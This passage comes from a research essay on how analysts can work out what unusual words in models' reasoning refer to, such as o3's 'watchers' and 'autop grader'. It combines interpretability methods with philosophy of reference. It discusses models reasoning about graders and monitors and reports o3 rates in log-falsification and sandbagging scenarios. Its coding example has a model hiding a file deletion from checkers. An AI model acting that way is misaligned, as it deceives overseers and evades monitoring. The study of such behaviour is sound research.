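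*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common methods push activations out of their natural range, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that an exchange can also succeed through a normally dormant pathway. The model would then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

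The analyst can check whether a changed activation is still plausible by counting how many standard deviations it lies from the average in each direction. If the directions are independent, the Mahalanobis distance is the square root of the sum of these counts squared. With standard deviations of 50 and 1, an activation that differs from the average by (60, 1) has a distance of √(1.2² + 1²), or about 1.6. A difference of (50, 4) is smaller overall but has a distance of √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, because the second number rarely varies that much.

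*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, flags any distance above 2 by default. That cut-off is too strict for long vectors. Even when activations consist of only ten independent, normally distributed numbers, about 95% of ordinary ones have a distance above 2. It is safer to measure the distances of real activations that were not used to estimate the average, and check whether the changed ones fall within the same range.

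The other essential control is a random change of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this control to test a direction that makes a model switch languages. In a vector of 2,048 numbers, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one under study. If random changes produce as much text about guards as the real exchange does, the exchange is not evidence for the gloss. Using the activation from one real occurrence in the exchange, instead of an average, also helps keep the change within the natural range.

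### Deleting and resampling

The third test is to remove a distinction from the model's activations and measure how its predictions change. For 53 words with two senses, Ait Hou and Hwa found neurons in GPT-2 that responded much more to one sense than the other. They then set each of these neurons to its average value, so that it no longer distinguished between the senses. The table shows the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A rise means the model predicts the text less well.

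| Neurons removed | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Respond to sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Respond equally to both | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is convincing, because removing its neurons did far more harm to the model's predictions on sentences using sense B than removing any other neurons did. The result for sense A is much weaker, because removing the neurons that responded to it changed perplexity by 0.55, while removing random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the opposite direction.

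The effects also weaken in larger models. Removing sense neurons changed the output probabilities three to five times as much as removing control neurons in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion. Someone using this method on "watchers" would have to choose the neurons using half of the word's occurrences and test them on the other half, because the neurons might otherwise reflect only accidents of the sample.

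Deleting the word from the text is simpler. The analyst cuts the transcript off right after "watchers" and has the model continue it 100 times with the word and 100 times without it. Suppose the model looks for a grader in 30 of the continuations with the word and 12 of those without it. If the word had no effect, a gap that large would occur only about once in 500 such comparisons. Removing the word can leave a broken sentence, so the analyst should also delete other words from similar positions as a control.

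Resampling avoids breaking the sentence. The analyst stops the transcript just before "watchers", prevents the model from writing that word, and records what it writes instead. If it mostly writes "graders" in passages from one group and "guards" in the other, that supports both glosses without the analyst suggesting either word. But the model may also change what the sentence says instead of just replacing the word, and the replacements will reflect the context as well as the word.

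Deleting a word shows only that it has an effect, and even a filler word can have one. Removing a whole stretch of illegible reasoning has the same problem. Support for a sense comes from a specific change that its gloss predicted, such as less searching for a grader in the first group and no such change in the second.

### Having a model describe the activations

Researchers have recently trained models to translate activations into words. An analyst could use one to suggest a gloss for each group or to check an existing gloss.

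In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model, called oracles, to answer questions about its activations. They inserted the activations among the tokens of a question, such as whether a text was positive, and trained on about a million examples with known answers. They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, on models that had learned facts about invented people, the oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

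Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often give wrong answers and don't indicate when they are unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can fail to detect particular concepts, so an oracle may not mention something that is there. If an oracle never mentions graders at the word "watchers", the analyst should check that it mentions them at the word "graders".

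A newer method needs no known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put an activation into words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. A description earned a higher reward when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

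This lets an analyst run an exchange test by editing text. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. In another test, Claude had been told that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers when asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often than a random change did. The second result is better evidence because the edit never mentioned odd numbers. For "watchers", an analyst could change "graders" to "guards" in the description and see what the model writes next.

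However, the descriptions contain many false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four describers released by Anthropic. They had another model answer questions about the source text using only the description, and separately checked each claim in the description against the source.

| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
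|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

In one case, the source gave a man's stage name and his real name, and the description included three made-up real names for him. The description was still right that the text was about somebody's real name. A claim can also be true of what the model was computing without any support in the text, so these figures probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model.

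Telling two similar accounts apart is much harder than picking out the right passage. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent accounts of the same activation with one to four false claims only 56–64% of the time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed individual claims and found that the rebuilt activation detectably depended on only about 2% of the prominent specific ones.

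The descriptions might therefore help show that one group of "watchers" is about assessment and the other about a story. They are far less likely to show whether the assessors are people or hidden tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

Some words also appear in descriptions regardless of the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looked for a particular word in descriptions of each of several fine-tuned models. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was the wrong answer. So if "grader" appears in 40% of descriptions of "watchers", the analyst needs to know how often it also appears in descriptions of "spreadsheet". Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and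 Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed ways to produce fewer false claims and to use activations from several layers and positions, but found that long training could make the describers worse at some auditing tasks.

### Putting o3's odd words into a prompt

The only test of this kind on o3's own vocabulary is an informal one from a forum discussion. A user asked o3 for a new sudoku puzzle and scattered odd words from its reasoning through the request, including "marinade", "disclaim" and "overshadow". o3's visible reasoning didn't mention them. When the user replaced them with other out-of-place words, such as "glitch", "quantum" and "buffer", o3 commented on the phrase but treated it as a matter of style. The user suggested that the odd words might act as padding with no meaning.

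Another user reran the second prompt, and o3 mentioned only wanting a "glitchy feel". The user then replaced the odd words with near-synonyms, such as "renounce" for "disclaim" and "sauce" for "marinade". O3 again mostly ignored them, apart from a brief remark about "renouncing references", though the prompt contained no such instruction. So o3 may ignore most stray words, and "glitch" may have stood out because it is a plausible theme for a puzzle.

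Both users seem to have relied on very few runs and on summaries of the reasoning, which may omit a remark that o3 made. Even a reliable result would not show what the words do in o3's own reasoning, because a model may treat "marinade" as a typo in a user's request and still use the word for some purpose when writing it itself.

### What outsiders can do with a closed model

Outsiders can test a closed model by changing the text of a prompt and counting how often the model behaves in each way. They can't swap its activations or have another model describe them. They often can't see the probabilities of its reasoning tokens, in which case they can't measure KL divergence directly.

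An analyst could paste in a published passage containing "watchers", ask the model to carry on with the task, and compare the results with those from versions that replace the word with "graders", "guards" or a neutral word. The outcome should be easy to count, such as whether the model looks for a scoring program. If the model does this in 30% of runs with one version and 50% with another, the analyst needs roughly 90 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A passage in a prompt isn't the same as the model's own reasoning, so a negative result would be weak evidence.

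Hewitt and colleagues' "lack" test shows that this approach can find a real effect. The word had come from Gemma, but when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for "a lack answer", the median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Known words can calibrate these tests too. Hewitt and colleagues also tried teaching a new word through ten examples in the prompt rather than by training. Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. An analyst could teach a closed model a word this way, then check whether replacing it with the correct definition changes the answers less than replacing it with a wrong one. If the test can't tell the two definitions apart for a word whose meaning is known, it is unlikely to settle what "watchers" means.

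## Fixing reference when the word has several senses, names a role or has shifted

Suppose the tests described so far show that the occurrences of "watchers" fall into two groups, and that exchanging activations between them changes the model's text as the glosses "graders" and "guards" predict. The analyst now knows roughly what the word means in each group, but not who the graders are in a particular task, or whether there are any. To find out, the analyst needs a link between the word and something in the situation. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of link, descriptive and causal, which can give different answers about what the same word refers to.

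### Descriptions and causes

On a description theory, a name refers to whatever fits a description that speakers associate with it. Michael Devitt's encyclopedia entry on reference gives the example of "Aristotle" and the associated description "the last great philosopher of antiquity". Later versions use a cluster of descriptions, and the name refers to whatever fits most of them. These theories explain well how a name can have a meaning but refer to nothing. "Vulcan" meant the planet orbiting between Mercury and the Sun, and there is no such planet.

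Around 1970, Saul Kripke objected that people often refer to someone they know little about or are wrong about. Almost everyone who has heard of Peano thinks he discovered Peano's axioms. Dedekind discovered them, but people who talk about Peano are not talking about Dedekind. In Kripke's picture, someone first gives a thing its name, and other people learn the name and pass it on, forming a chain. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) explains that each learner has to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the chain.

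Gareth Evans agreed that reference needs a causal link, but he placed it between an object and the information that speakers associate with a name. According to Yang's *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* (2017), Evans held that the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information.

These accounts can give different referents for "Redwood" in GPT-5's reasoning. Suppose the model associates the word with "the organisation running this test" while METR is testing it. On a description theory, "Redwood" then refers to METR, and the model has made no mistake. On Kripke's account, it refers to Redwood Research if the model picked the word up from text about that organisation, so the model is wrong about who is testing it. On Evans's account, the referent depends on where the model's information came from. If it came from text about safety tests by many organisations, there may be no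 dominant source and so no single referent. METR concluded that the model had named the wrong organisation, which assumes something like Kripke's account.

Both kinds of link have a known weakness. Hao writes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that description theories can't explain how a scientific term keeps its referent when the theory around it changes, and that critics accuse causal theories of making reference too easy. The second problem is worse for language models. If a grader's scores helped train a model, the grader has influenced every word the model writes, including "the". So a causal link between the grader and the word "watchers" has to be more specific. For example, the model might use the word more often, or in different sentences, when its prompt contains signs of a grader.

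Activations alone don't fully determine what a word refers to. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. Someone on Earth in 1750 and his duplicate on that planet would associate the same descriptions with "water" but refer to different liquids. An analyst could create a similar case by running a model twice on the same prompt, with a hidden monitor switched on only the second time. If the random choices are also the same, the two transcripts and all their activations will be identical. Yet the model's word "watchers" could refer to nothing in the first run and to the monitor in the second. The analyst therefore also needs records such as the scoring code and the monitoring settings.

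### Several senses: fixing reference one occurrence at a time

If a word has several senses, the analyst has to fix its reference separately for each occurrence. The best-known model for this comes from a 1978 paper by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, which Balashov and Rosenberg reprint in *Philosophy of Science* (2002).

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning substances give off something called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley heated mercury oxide and collected a gas, now known as oxygen, in which things burned unusually well. He concluded that it was air without its phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air". Since no substance is given off in all burning, there is no phlogiston to remove, and the term seems to refer to nothing. But when Priestley reported that his breast felt "peculiarly light and easy" after he breathed dephlogisticated air, he seems to have used the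 term to refer to the oxygen he had breathed.

Kitcher argues that some occurrences of "dephlogisticated air" refer to oxygen and others to nothing. He traces each occurrence back to an initiating event, in which somebody had contact with a thing or singled it out by description. When Priestley inferred that the gas left after heating the calx must be dephlogisticated air, he was relying on an older definition of phlogiston, so that occurrence refers to nothing. When he reported breathing the gas, his use of the term went back to his contact with it, so it refers to oxygen. Kitcher chooses between possible initiating events by asking which one best explains why the writer wrote the sentence, assuming that the writer's beliefs and desires relate to the world much as ours do.

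Ladyman (2011), however, argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* that some central terms of the phlogiston theory can count as referring rather than empty, because the theory partly described the real structure of the world.

Kitcher's assumption about beliefs and desires is also riskier when applied to a language model than to a chemist. An experiment can partly replace the assumption. If the analyst thinks an occurrence of "watchers" comes from a test script in the prompt, they can remove the script, rerun the task many times, and see whether the model still writes similar sentences.

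Kitcher's paper also lists four ways in which an attempt to fix a term's reference can turn out:

1. One rule covers every occurrence.
2. The referent varies, but the interpreter can identify it each time.
3. The interpreter can only narrow some occurrences down to a list of candidates.
4. The interpreter can't even make a list.

METR's attempt to understand "marinade" ended with the fourth outcome. An analyst studying "watchers" in a task with two known checkers should usually be able to reach at least the third.

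### When a word refers partly to each of two things

Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), considered a case in which no further evidence would settle what a word referred to. Physicists now distinguish an object's proper mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does. An object with a proper mass of 1 kg, moving at 60% of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 1 / √(1 − 0.6²), or 1.25 kg. Followers of Newton used "mass" without making this distinction. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Field's view, no fact determines which quantity they were referring to, and the word partially referred to both. A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

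Kitcher's and Field's accounts can give different results for the same sentence from a model. Suppose a coding task has two checkers, a set of tests that checks only the final files and a monitor that records every deletion. The model deletes a file and writes, "The watchers won't see the deleted file." It has just read the test script and worked out which files the script opens, so Kitcher's method traces "the watchers" to the script.

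| Sentence | If "watchers" means the tests | If it means the monitor | Kitcher's verdict | Field's verdict, if the word partly refers to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The watchers won't see the deleted file" | True | False | True | Neither |
| "The watchers will see the final files" | True | True | True | True |

On Kitcher's account, the model was right about the tests but had overlooked the monitor. Field's account implies that the model treated two checkers as one, and that its sentence was neither right nor wrong. Kitcher accepts that an interpreter may be unable to tell which event fixed the word's reference in a particular use, but on his account there would still be a correct answer.

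The second sentence shows that the disagreement often makes no difference. Papineau (1996) similarly argues that imprecise definitions of scientific terms usually still settle the referent and need refining only in special cases. An analyst can therefore save time by first checking whether the candidates differ in a way that affects the sentence.

If they differ, the analyst can rerun the task without the test script, then without any description of the monitor. If the model stops writing such sentences only when the script is removed, that favours Kitcher's reading. If the model keeps writing them as long as either checker is present, it may be treating the two as one, which favours Field's.

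One experiment suggests that o3 doesn't always make the same distinctions as researchers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the model's activations along directions meant to separate "evaluation" from "deployment". The OpenAI post reports mixed results, but in some tests, pushing the activations either way removed the misaligned behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya took this as support for their view that the distinction is the wrong one for this model. It is only weak evidence about reference, because the directions may have measured the distinction poorly and nobody tested a particular word.

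### Role terms

A role term has a single sense, so the analyst needs to find the rule that gives its meaning, like the rule for "I" described earlier, and apply it to each task. David Kaplan called such a rule the word's character, and he called what the rule yields in a particular context the word's content. If the character of "watchers" is "whoever checks the work in this task", its content in a given task is that task's checker, if there is one.

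The context is harder to identify for "watchers" than for "I". In the survey scenario described earlier, an AI Safety Review Board checks the model's answers within the story, while the real scoring happens outside it. Under the same rule, "watchers" refers to the board if the model is reasoning within the story, and to the scorer if it is reasoning about the test. The model may also be recalling another task, in which case "watchers" refers to that task's checkers, or to nobody if the model made the task up.

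Kripke's work suggests a way to tell a role term from a name. A name keeps its referent when people discuss imagined situations, while an ordinary description can pick out someone else. If Aristotle had died young, the description "the last great philosopher of antiquity" would have fitted Plato, but the name "Aristotle" would still refer to Aristotle. The analyst can look for passages in which the model imagines a different set-up, though these may be rare. For example, "if this were a real deployment, the watchers would be the users" makes sense if "watchers" is a role term, but not if it names a particular team.

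A model can also be wrong about who fills the role. It might think the review board is checking its work when only a scoring program is. If "watchers" means "whoever checks the work", the word refers to the program, even though the model's caution was about the board. The analyst should record both the actual checker and the one the model seems to have had in mind. The first is needed to judge whether the model's claims were true, but the second is usually more useful for explaining its behaviour.

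Sometimes it is unclear whether the role has been filled. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found reasoning about oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. They point out that companies monitor some internal use and could later train on transcripts from deployment, so a conversation that nobody is grading could be graded months later. In such a conversation, "whoever is grading this now" would refer to nothing, but "whoever grades this" might refer to the later grader, just as "the next president" can refer to someone before the election.

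### When a new use replaces the old one

Evans's most famous example is "Madagascar". In the slightly simplified version that Michaelson uses, the name first referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors, intended to use it as they did, and mistakenly wrote that Madagascar was an island. European mapmakers then put an island with that name off the east coast of Africa. Around 1500, a Portuguese captain found a large island there and took it for the one on his map. "Madagascar" now refers to that island, although the chain of speakers leads back to the mainland and nobody in it decided to change the name's meaning. According to Burgess's *Madagascar revisited* (2014), the decisive shift actually came in the sixteenth century, long after Polo's death.

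Evans could explain the change by pointing out that most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, instead explains it by what he calls multiple grounding. People tie a name to its bearer when they first give the name, and again whenever they use it in the bearer's presence. Once sailors had repeatedly called the island "Madagascar" while looking at it, and no longer used the name for the mainland, the original naming mattered very little.

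Michaelson adds that one may have to wait to find out whether an odd use was a slip or the start of a new use. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first instance of scat singing only because of how jazz developed afterwards. Similarly, a model that calls an outside grader "scoreboard" once might be making a mistake, but if later checkpoints do so regularly, that occurrence may count as an early example of a new use.

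To apply multiple grounding to a model, the analyst must decide what counts as a grounding. The natural candidates are training episodes in which the model used the word while dealing with the thing, because training lastingly changes the model's parameters. An ordinary conversation can also link "watchers" to a review board, but the link ends with the conversation unless someone trains the model on it.

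Counting these episodes could mislead. Suppose "scoreboard" appeared with a game's own score in 400 early episodes and with an outside grader in 100 late ones. The count favours the game's score by 4 to 1, but the later training may have largely overwritten the earlier habit. If 45 of 50 occurrences sampled from the late checkpoint can be traced to signs of a grader, that sample is better evidence than the total count of how the checkpoint uses the word.

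Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, calls the set of events that can initiate uses of a term its reference potential. New discoveries add events to this set and later ones remove some, so the set can change completely over time even though each stage overlaps with the next. If "scoreboard" changes this way, some of its occurrences at intermediate checkpoints will go back to a game's score and others to a grader. At those checkpoints, the analyst should fix reference for each occurrence instead of assigning one referent to the whole checkpoint.

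A gloss that works for one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one, including the released model. The OpenAI post compares o3 at the end of its capabilities training with the deployed version. The table shows the share of samples that contained reasoning about outside feedback or oversight.

| Scenario | End of capabilities training | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
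| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | 23.5% | 54.5% |

These figures don't measure what any word means. But even if "watchers" referred to an outside grader in most Log Falsification transcripts before deployment, an analyst couldn't assume that it still did afterwards, because the model had almost stopped writing about such things in that scenario. It would be safer to repeat the labelling and gloss tests on the deployed model, and to state which checkpoint each gloss applies to.

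### The "autop grader"

In some transcripts, o3 reasons about an "OpenAI autop grader". A reader of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Balesni, Schoen and colleagues, 2025) asked in an online discussion how the model had learned what this was. The reader had tried to get the released o3 to explain "autop", without much success.

Schoen suggested that "autop" might refer to a specific grader that o3 learned about in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. But he leaned towards reading it as a loose label for many things to do with the harness, the software that runs and scores a task, because its uses varied so much. In one transcript, for example, "autop-run" seemed to mean something like a test harness. The reader had assumed that "autop" named a particular piece of software but agreed that Schoen's reading was simpler and fitted the transcripts.

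Schoen also found that o3 hardly used "autop" at the start of its capabilities training and used it much more by the end. This rise fits both hypotheses. A model could have learned a grader's name in pretraining but rarely mentioned it until reinforcement learning led it to reason about graders. It could also have learned "autop" as the name of a specific program in its training tasks, without having seen the name in pretraining.

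The word's origin wouldn't settle what it refers to either. Schoen's best guess is that it comes from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for generating prompts automatically. If so, the word has already shifted from writing prompts to running and scoring tasks, much as "Madagascar" shifted from the mainland to the island.

Other evidence could separate the hypotheses better:

| What to check | If "autop" names a specific grader | If it is a loose label |
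|---|---|---|
| The training text and tasks | They contain a program with that name | They may not contain the word at all |
| Details o3 gives in separate runs, such as file names and scoring rules | They agree with each other and with the program | They change with the task |
| A prompt that describes several graders | o3 uses "autop" for only one of them | o3 uses it for any of them |
| The effect of replacing "autop" with "automatic" | o3's predictions change noticeably | They hardly change |

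OpenAI could start by searching the training data for "autop", which is easy to do. If the word never appears there, o3 can't have learned it as the name of a real grader. Finding it would not prove that o3 always uses it for the same grader, because o3 might have learned the name of one program and extended it to others, as people do when they call any vacuum cleaner a "hoover".

Consistent details, like those people give of Santa Claus, are also not enough unless they match a real program.

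The prompt with several graders addresses what philosophers call the qua-problem. Someone who points at a tiger and names it is also pointing at a mammal and a quadruped. Kitcher answers that the name refers to tigers because the speaker would refuse to apply it to many other mammals and quadrupeds. Similarly, if o3 learned "autop" from one scoring script, the word could name that script, a family of scripts or scoring software in general. The analyst can find out which by seeing what o3 refuses to call "autop".

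Variety of use can be strong evidence even in a small sample. Suppose a specific name would apply to a scoring program in 90% of its uses, and a loose label in only 50%. If 6 of 10 occurrences from separate runs are about scoring programs and 4 are about other parts of the harness, the loose label makes that result about 18 times as likely:

0.5¹⁰ / (0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴) ≈ 18.

The 90% and 50% are guesses, and allowing for looser use of names would weaken the result. For example, "Google" names a company, but people also say "a Google search" and "googling". Schoen's reading is still more likely on the evidence he describes, although a search of the training data could overturn it.

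Even if "autop" is a loose label, the phrase "OpenAI autop grader" might still refer to something. It could mean roughly "OpenAI's automatic grader", which is a role term. If OpenAI scores a task with a program, the phrase would refer to that program, even if o3 had never come across it, but it might refer to nothing if another organisation scores the task.

### Whether a model's words refer at all

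A critic might reply that none of these accounts applies to a language model. Kripke's requires people picking up a name to intend to keep its reference. Kitcher writes that a speaker with no general intention to follow other people's usage is "more like a parrot", whose sounds don't refer to anything. If a model has no intentions, its words would seem not to refer to anything either.

A milder objection is that a model's words refer, but only through human usage. "Cicero" in a model's text would refer to Cicero because people use the name for him. "Watchers" could then mean only what English speakers mean by it. "Autop" would refer to nothing, unless people already use it as a name.

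The case of Cicero partly answers both objections. Someone who knows only that he was a famous Roman orator can still refer to him, because other people have passed the name on. So a speaker can refer to a thing without having had contact with it, or even knowing a description that singles it out. A model trained on human text has inherited the same names, although a critic can still ask whether it intends to follow common usage.

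New uses need a different answer, and Michaelson's treatment of "Madagascar" provides the best one. Polo intended to use the name as the sailors did, so his intentions can't explain why its referent changed. Michaelson proposes that a new practice exists once people routinely use a word to coordinate their thoughts and actions on a thing. An analyst can check the part about actions. If a model writes "grader", searches for a scoring program, and stops searching when it finds one, the word helps direct the model's actions towards that program. Several agents using the word to direct one another to the same program would fit Michaelson's account better, because it concerns a practice that speakers share.

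This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Polo didn't intend to start a new use, but he and his readers had other intentions and thoughts, and Michaelson's proposal relies on thoughts as well as actions. Someone who denies that models think can accept all the experimental results and still deny that the models' words refer.

The analyst can restate most findings in a form that this critic could accept. For example, they can write that the hidden tests best explain why the model used "watchers" at that point, instead of writing that the word refers to the tests. They can check either claim by removing the tests from the prompt and rerunning the task. The restatement works less well for a word like "Redwood" in a task that doesn't involve Redwood Research, because only human usage, or some intention of the model's, could then make the word refer to the organisation.

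## When the word has one broad or vague meaning

When a model uses "Redwood" in a task that has nothing to do with Redwood Research, the word might still be the organisation's name, it might have become a broader word for safety testing in general, or it might have several related senses. Linguists have to make the same distinction with ordinary words, and their tests can be adapted to a model.

### "Bank", "cousin" and "tall"

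"Bank" has several senses, "cousin" is general, since it leaves the person's sex open, and "tall" is vague in the same way as "bald".

A word doesn't have several senses just because another language draws finer distinctions. According to LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, the Mayan language Tzeltal reportedly has 25 words for different ways of carrying something, yet English "carry" doesn't have 25 senses.

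Vagueness is also easy to confuse with a lack of information. LibreTexts quotes an example from Gillon about Canadian towns, using 1991 populations. Montreal, with about a million people, is definitely a city, and Kingsville, with 5,716, definitely isn't. Red Deer, with 58,145, is a borderline case, and learning more about it wouldn't settle the question. An analyst can use this distinction to sort the passages that labellers mark "cannot tell". If labellers can decide whether "Redwood" applies once they have the full details of the task, they only lacked information. If they still can't decide, the word is probably vague.

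### Three tests for several senses

The zeugma test uses a word once in a sentence where it must have two readings. "Mary and her visa expired on the same day" sounds like a joke because "expired" has to mean both "died" and "ran out".

The "and so" test makes two clauses share a verb phrase. "John saw her duck, and so did Bill" can mean that both men saw a bird or that both saw a movement, but not one of each.

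Under the contradiction test, a word has more than one sense if a sentence containing it can be both true and false of the same case. An elderly mother can say that her sons and daughters are no longer children but are still her children, so "child" has two senses.

| Test | "bank" | "cousin" | "tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeugma | "The bank was muddy and raised its fees": odd | "My cousins are Ann and Tom": natural | "The boy and his father are both tall": natural |
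| "And so" | "The heron left the bank, and so did the cashier": odd unless both left the same kind of bank | "John is my cousin, and so is Mary": natural | "The boy is tall, and so is his father": natural |
| Contradiction | "This is a bank, but not a bank": possible beside a river | "She is my cousin and she is not my cousin": a contradiction | "He is tall and he is not tall": a contradiction if the standard stays the same |

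The standard matters because a man can be tall for a gymnast and short for a basketball player. The tests separate "bank" from the other two words, but they don't separate "cousin" from "tall", which, unlike "cousin", has borderline cases.

Zwicky and Sadock (1975), in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, found that the "and so" test can't detect a narrow sense that falls inside a broad one, a limit that matters for "Redwood". "Dog" can mean any dog or only a male one. "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" can be true when one animal is male and the other female, but this doesn't show that "dog" has a single sense, because the sentence is true anyway on the broad sense. The contradiction test can detect the narrow sense, since "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense, while "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" doesn't.

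If "Redwood" has both a narrow sense, Redwood Research, and a broad one, any safety tester, the "and so" test will miss the difference.

### Why linguists distrust the tests

Geeraerts (1993), in *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries*, argued that the tests can contradict each other and that a single test can give different results in different contexts. One of his tests, which goes back to Aristotle, counts the definitions a word needs if each is as broad as possible while still setting the word apart from others. "Dog" needs only one, since its general sense includes male dogs, but the contradiction test gives it two senses.

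Small changes of wording can also reverse a result. Geeraerts's *Sense individuation* repeats an example from Norrick. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" is odd because it mixes the dissertation's contents with the paper it is printed on, but "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking though yellowed with age" is natural.

Another of his examples, taken from Cruse, is the verb "like". It sounds fine to say that John likes blondes and racehorses, racehorses and fast cars, or fast cars and elegant clothes, and the chain continues to vintage port and marshmallows, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" sounds wrong. Cruse concluded that it makes no sense to ask how many senses "like" has. The uses of "redwood" could form a similar chain, from an organisation to its tests, to other organisations' tests, to any scoring program. Such a chain would fit vectors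 whose similarity falls off smoothly.

According to Kudrnacova's summary in *Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in Polysemy*, David Tuggy's 1993 article on the same problem places polysemy roughly halfway between ambiguity and vagueness. Human ratings support the idea of a scale. For *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), 192 people made 8,640 judgements of sentences that forced two readings onto one use of a word. Their ratings formed a continuum, with average acceptability of 0.64 for words with related senses and 0.41 for words with unrelated ones. The zeugma test therefore gives some evidence of whether a word's senses are related, but no single cut-off separates the two kinds of word.

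Some dictionary writers doubt that a word has a fixed set of senses. The title of Kilgarriff (1997), *I don't believe in word senses*, quotes the lexicographer Sue Atkins. Kilgarriff treats the recorded uses of a word as the basic facts and its senses as groupings of those uses that people make for a purpose. Hanks (2000), in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, raised similar doubts after more than 30 years of writing definitions.

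On Kilgarriff's view, two analysts could group the uses of "Redwood" differently and both be correct. Someone checking whether GPT-5 misidentifies its testers has to separate uses for the organisation from the rest, while someone counting how often its reasoning concerns being tested can put them all together. This is a good reason to state the purpose before counting the senses of a word like "Redwood". Some groupings are still better than others. The river and money senses of "bank", for example, are distinct on almost any test and for almost any purpose.

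### Adapting the tests to a model

A model's probabilities can take the place of a speaker's sense that a sentence is odd. The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of about 2.3 nats. The surprisal of a clause is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

"The heron left the bank, and so did the cashier" will have a high surprisal partly because herons and cashiers rarely appear together. To remove that part, the analyst can compare it with a version that repeats the phrase, "and the cashier left the bank", which lets "bank" change its meaning. Zwicky and Sadock describe a similar comparison for human speakers. These surprisals for the second clause are invented:

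| Word and second subject | "And so" version | Repeated version |
|---|---|---|
| "bank", the otter | 10 | 14 |
| "bank", the cashier | 17 | 18 |
| "cousin", Peter | 7 | 10 |
| "cousin", Mary | 8 | 11 |

For "bank", changing the otter to the cashier adds 7 nats in the "and so" version and 4 in the version that repeats the word. The 3-nat difference is the penalty for forcing one reading onto both clauses. After "John is my cousin", changing Peter to Mary adds 1 nat in both versions, so "cousin" shows no penalty. Zwicky and Sadock note that repeating a word in two senses can also sound slightly odd, so the subtraction may understate the penalty.

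The analyst needs dozens of sentences per word, because a few nats could come from accidents of wording. Scott and colleagues' list of ambiguous words is a convenient source of controls. "Organ", "pitcher" and "plane" suit the "and so" test because each is a noun in both of its sentences. "Novel" doesn't, because it is a noun in one sentence and an adjective in the other.

Researchers have tried parts of this method on other words. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) compares the surprisal of the same modal verb, such as "must", after a context that suggests obligation and after one that suggests likelihood. This measures which sense a model predicts more strongly, but it assumes that the verb has two senses.

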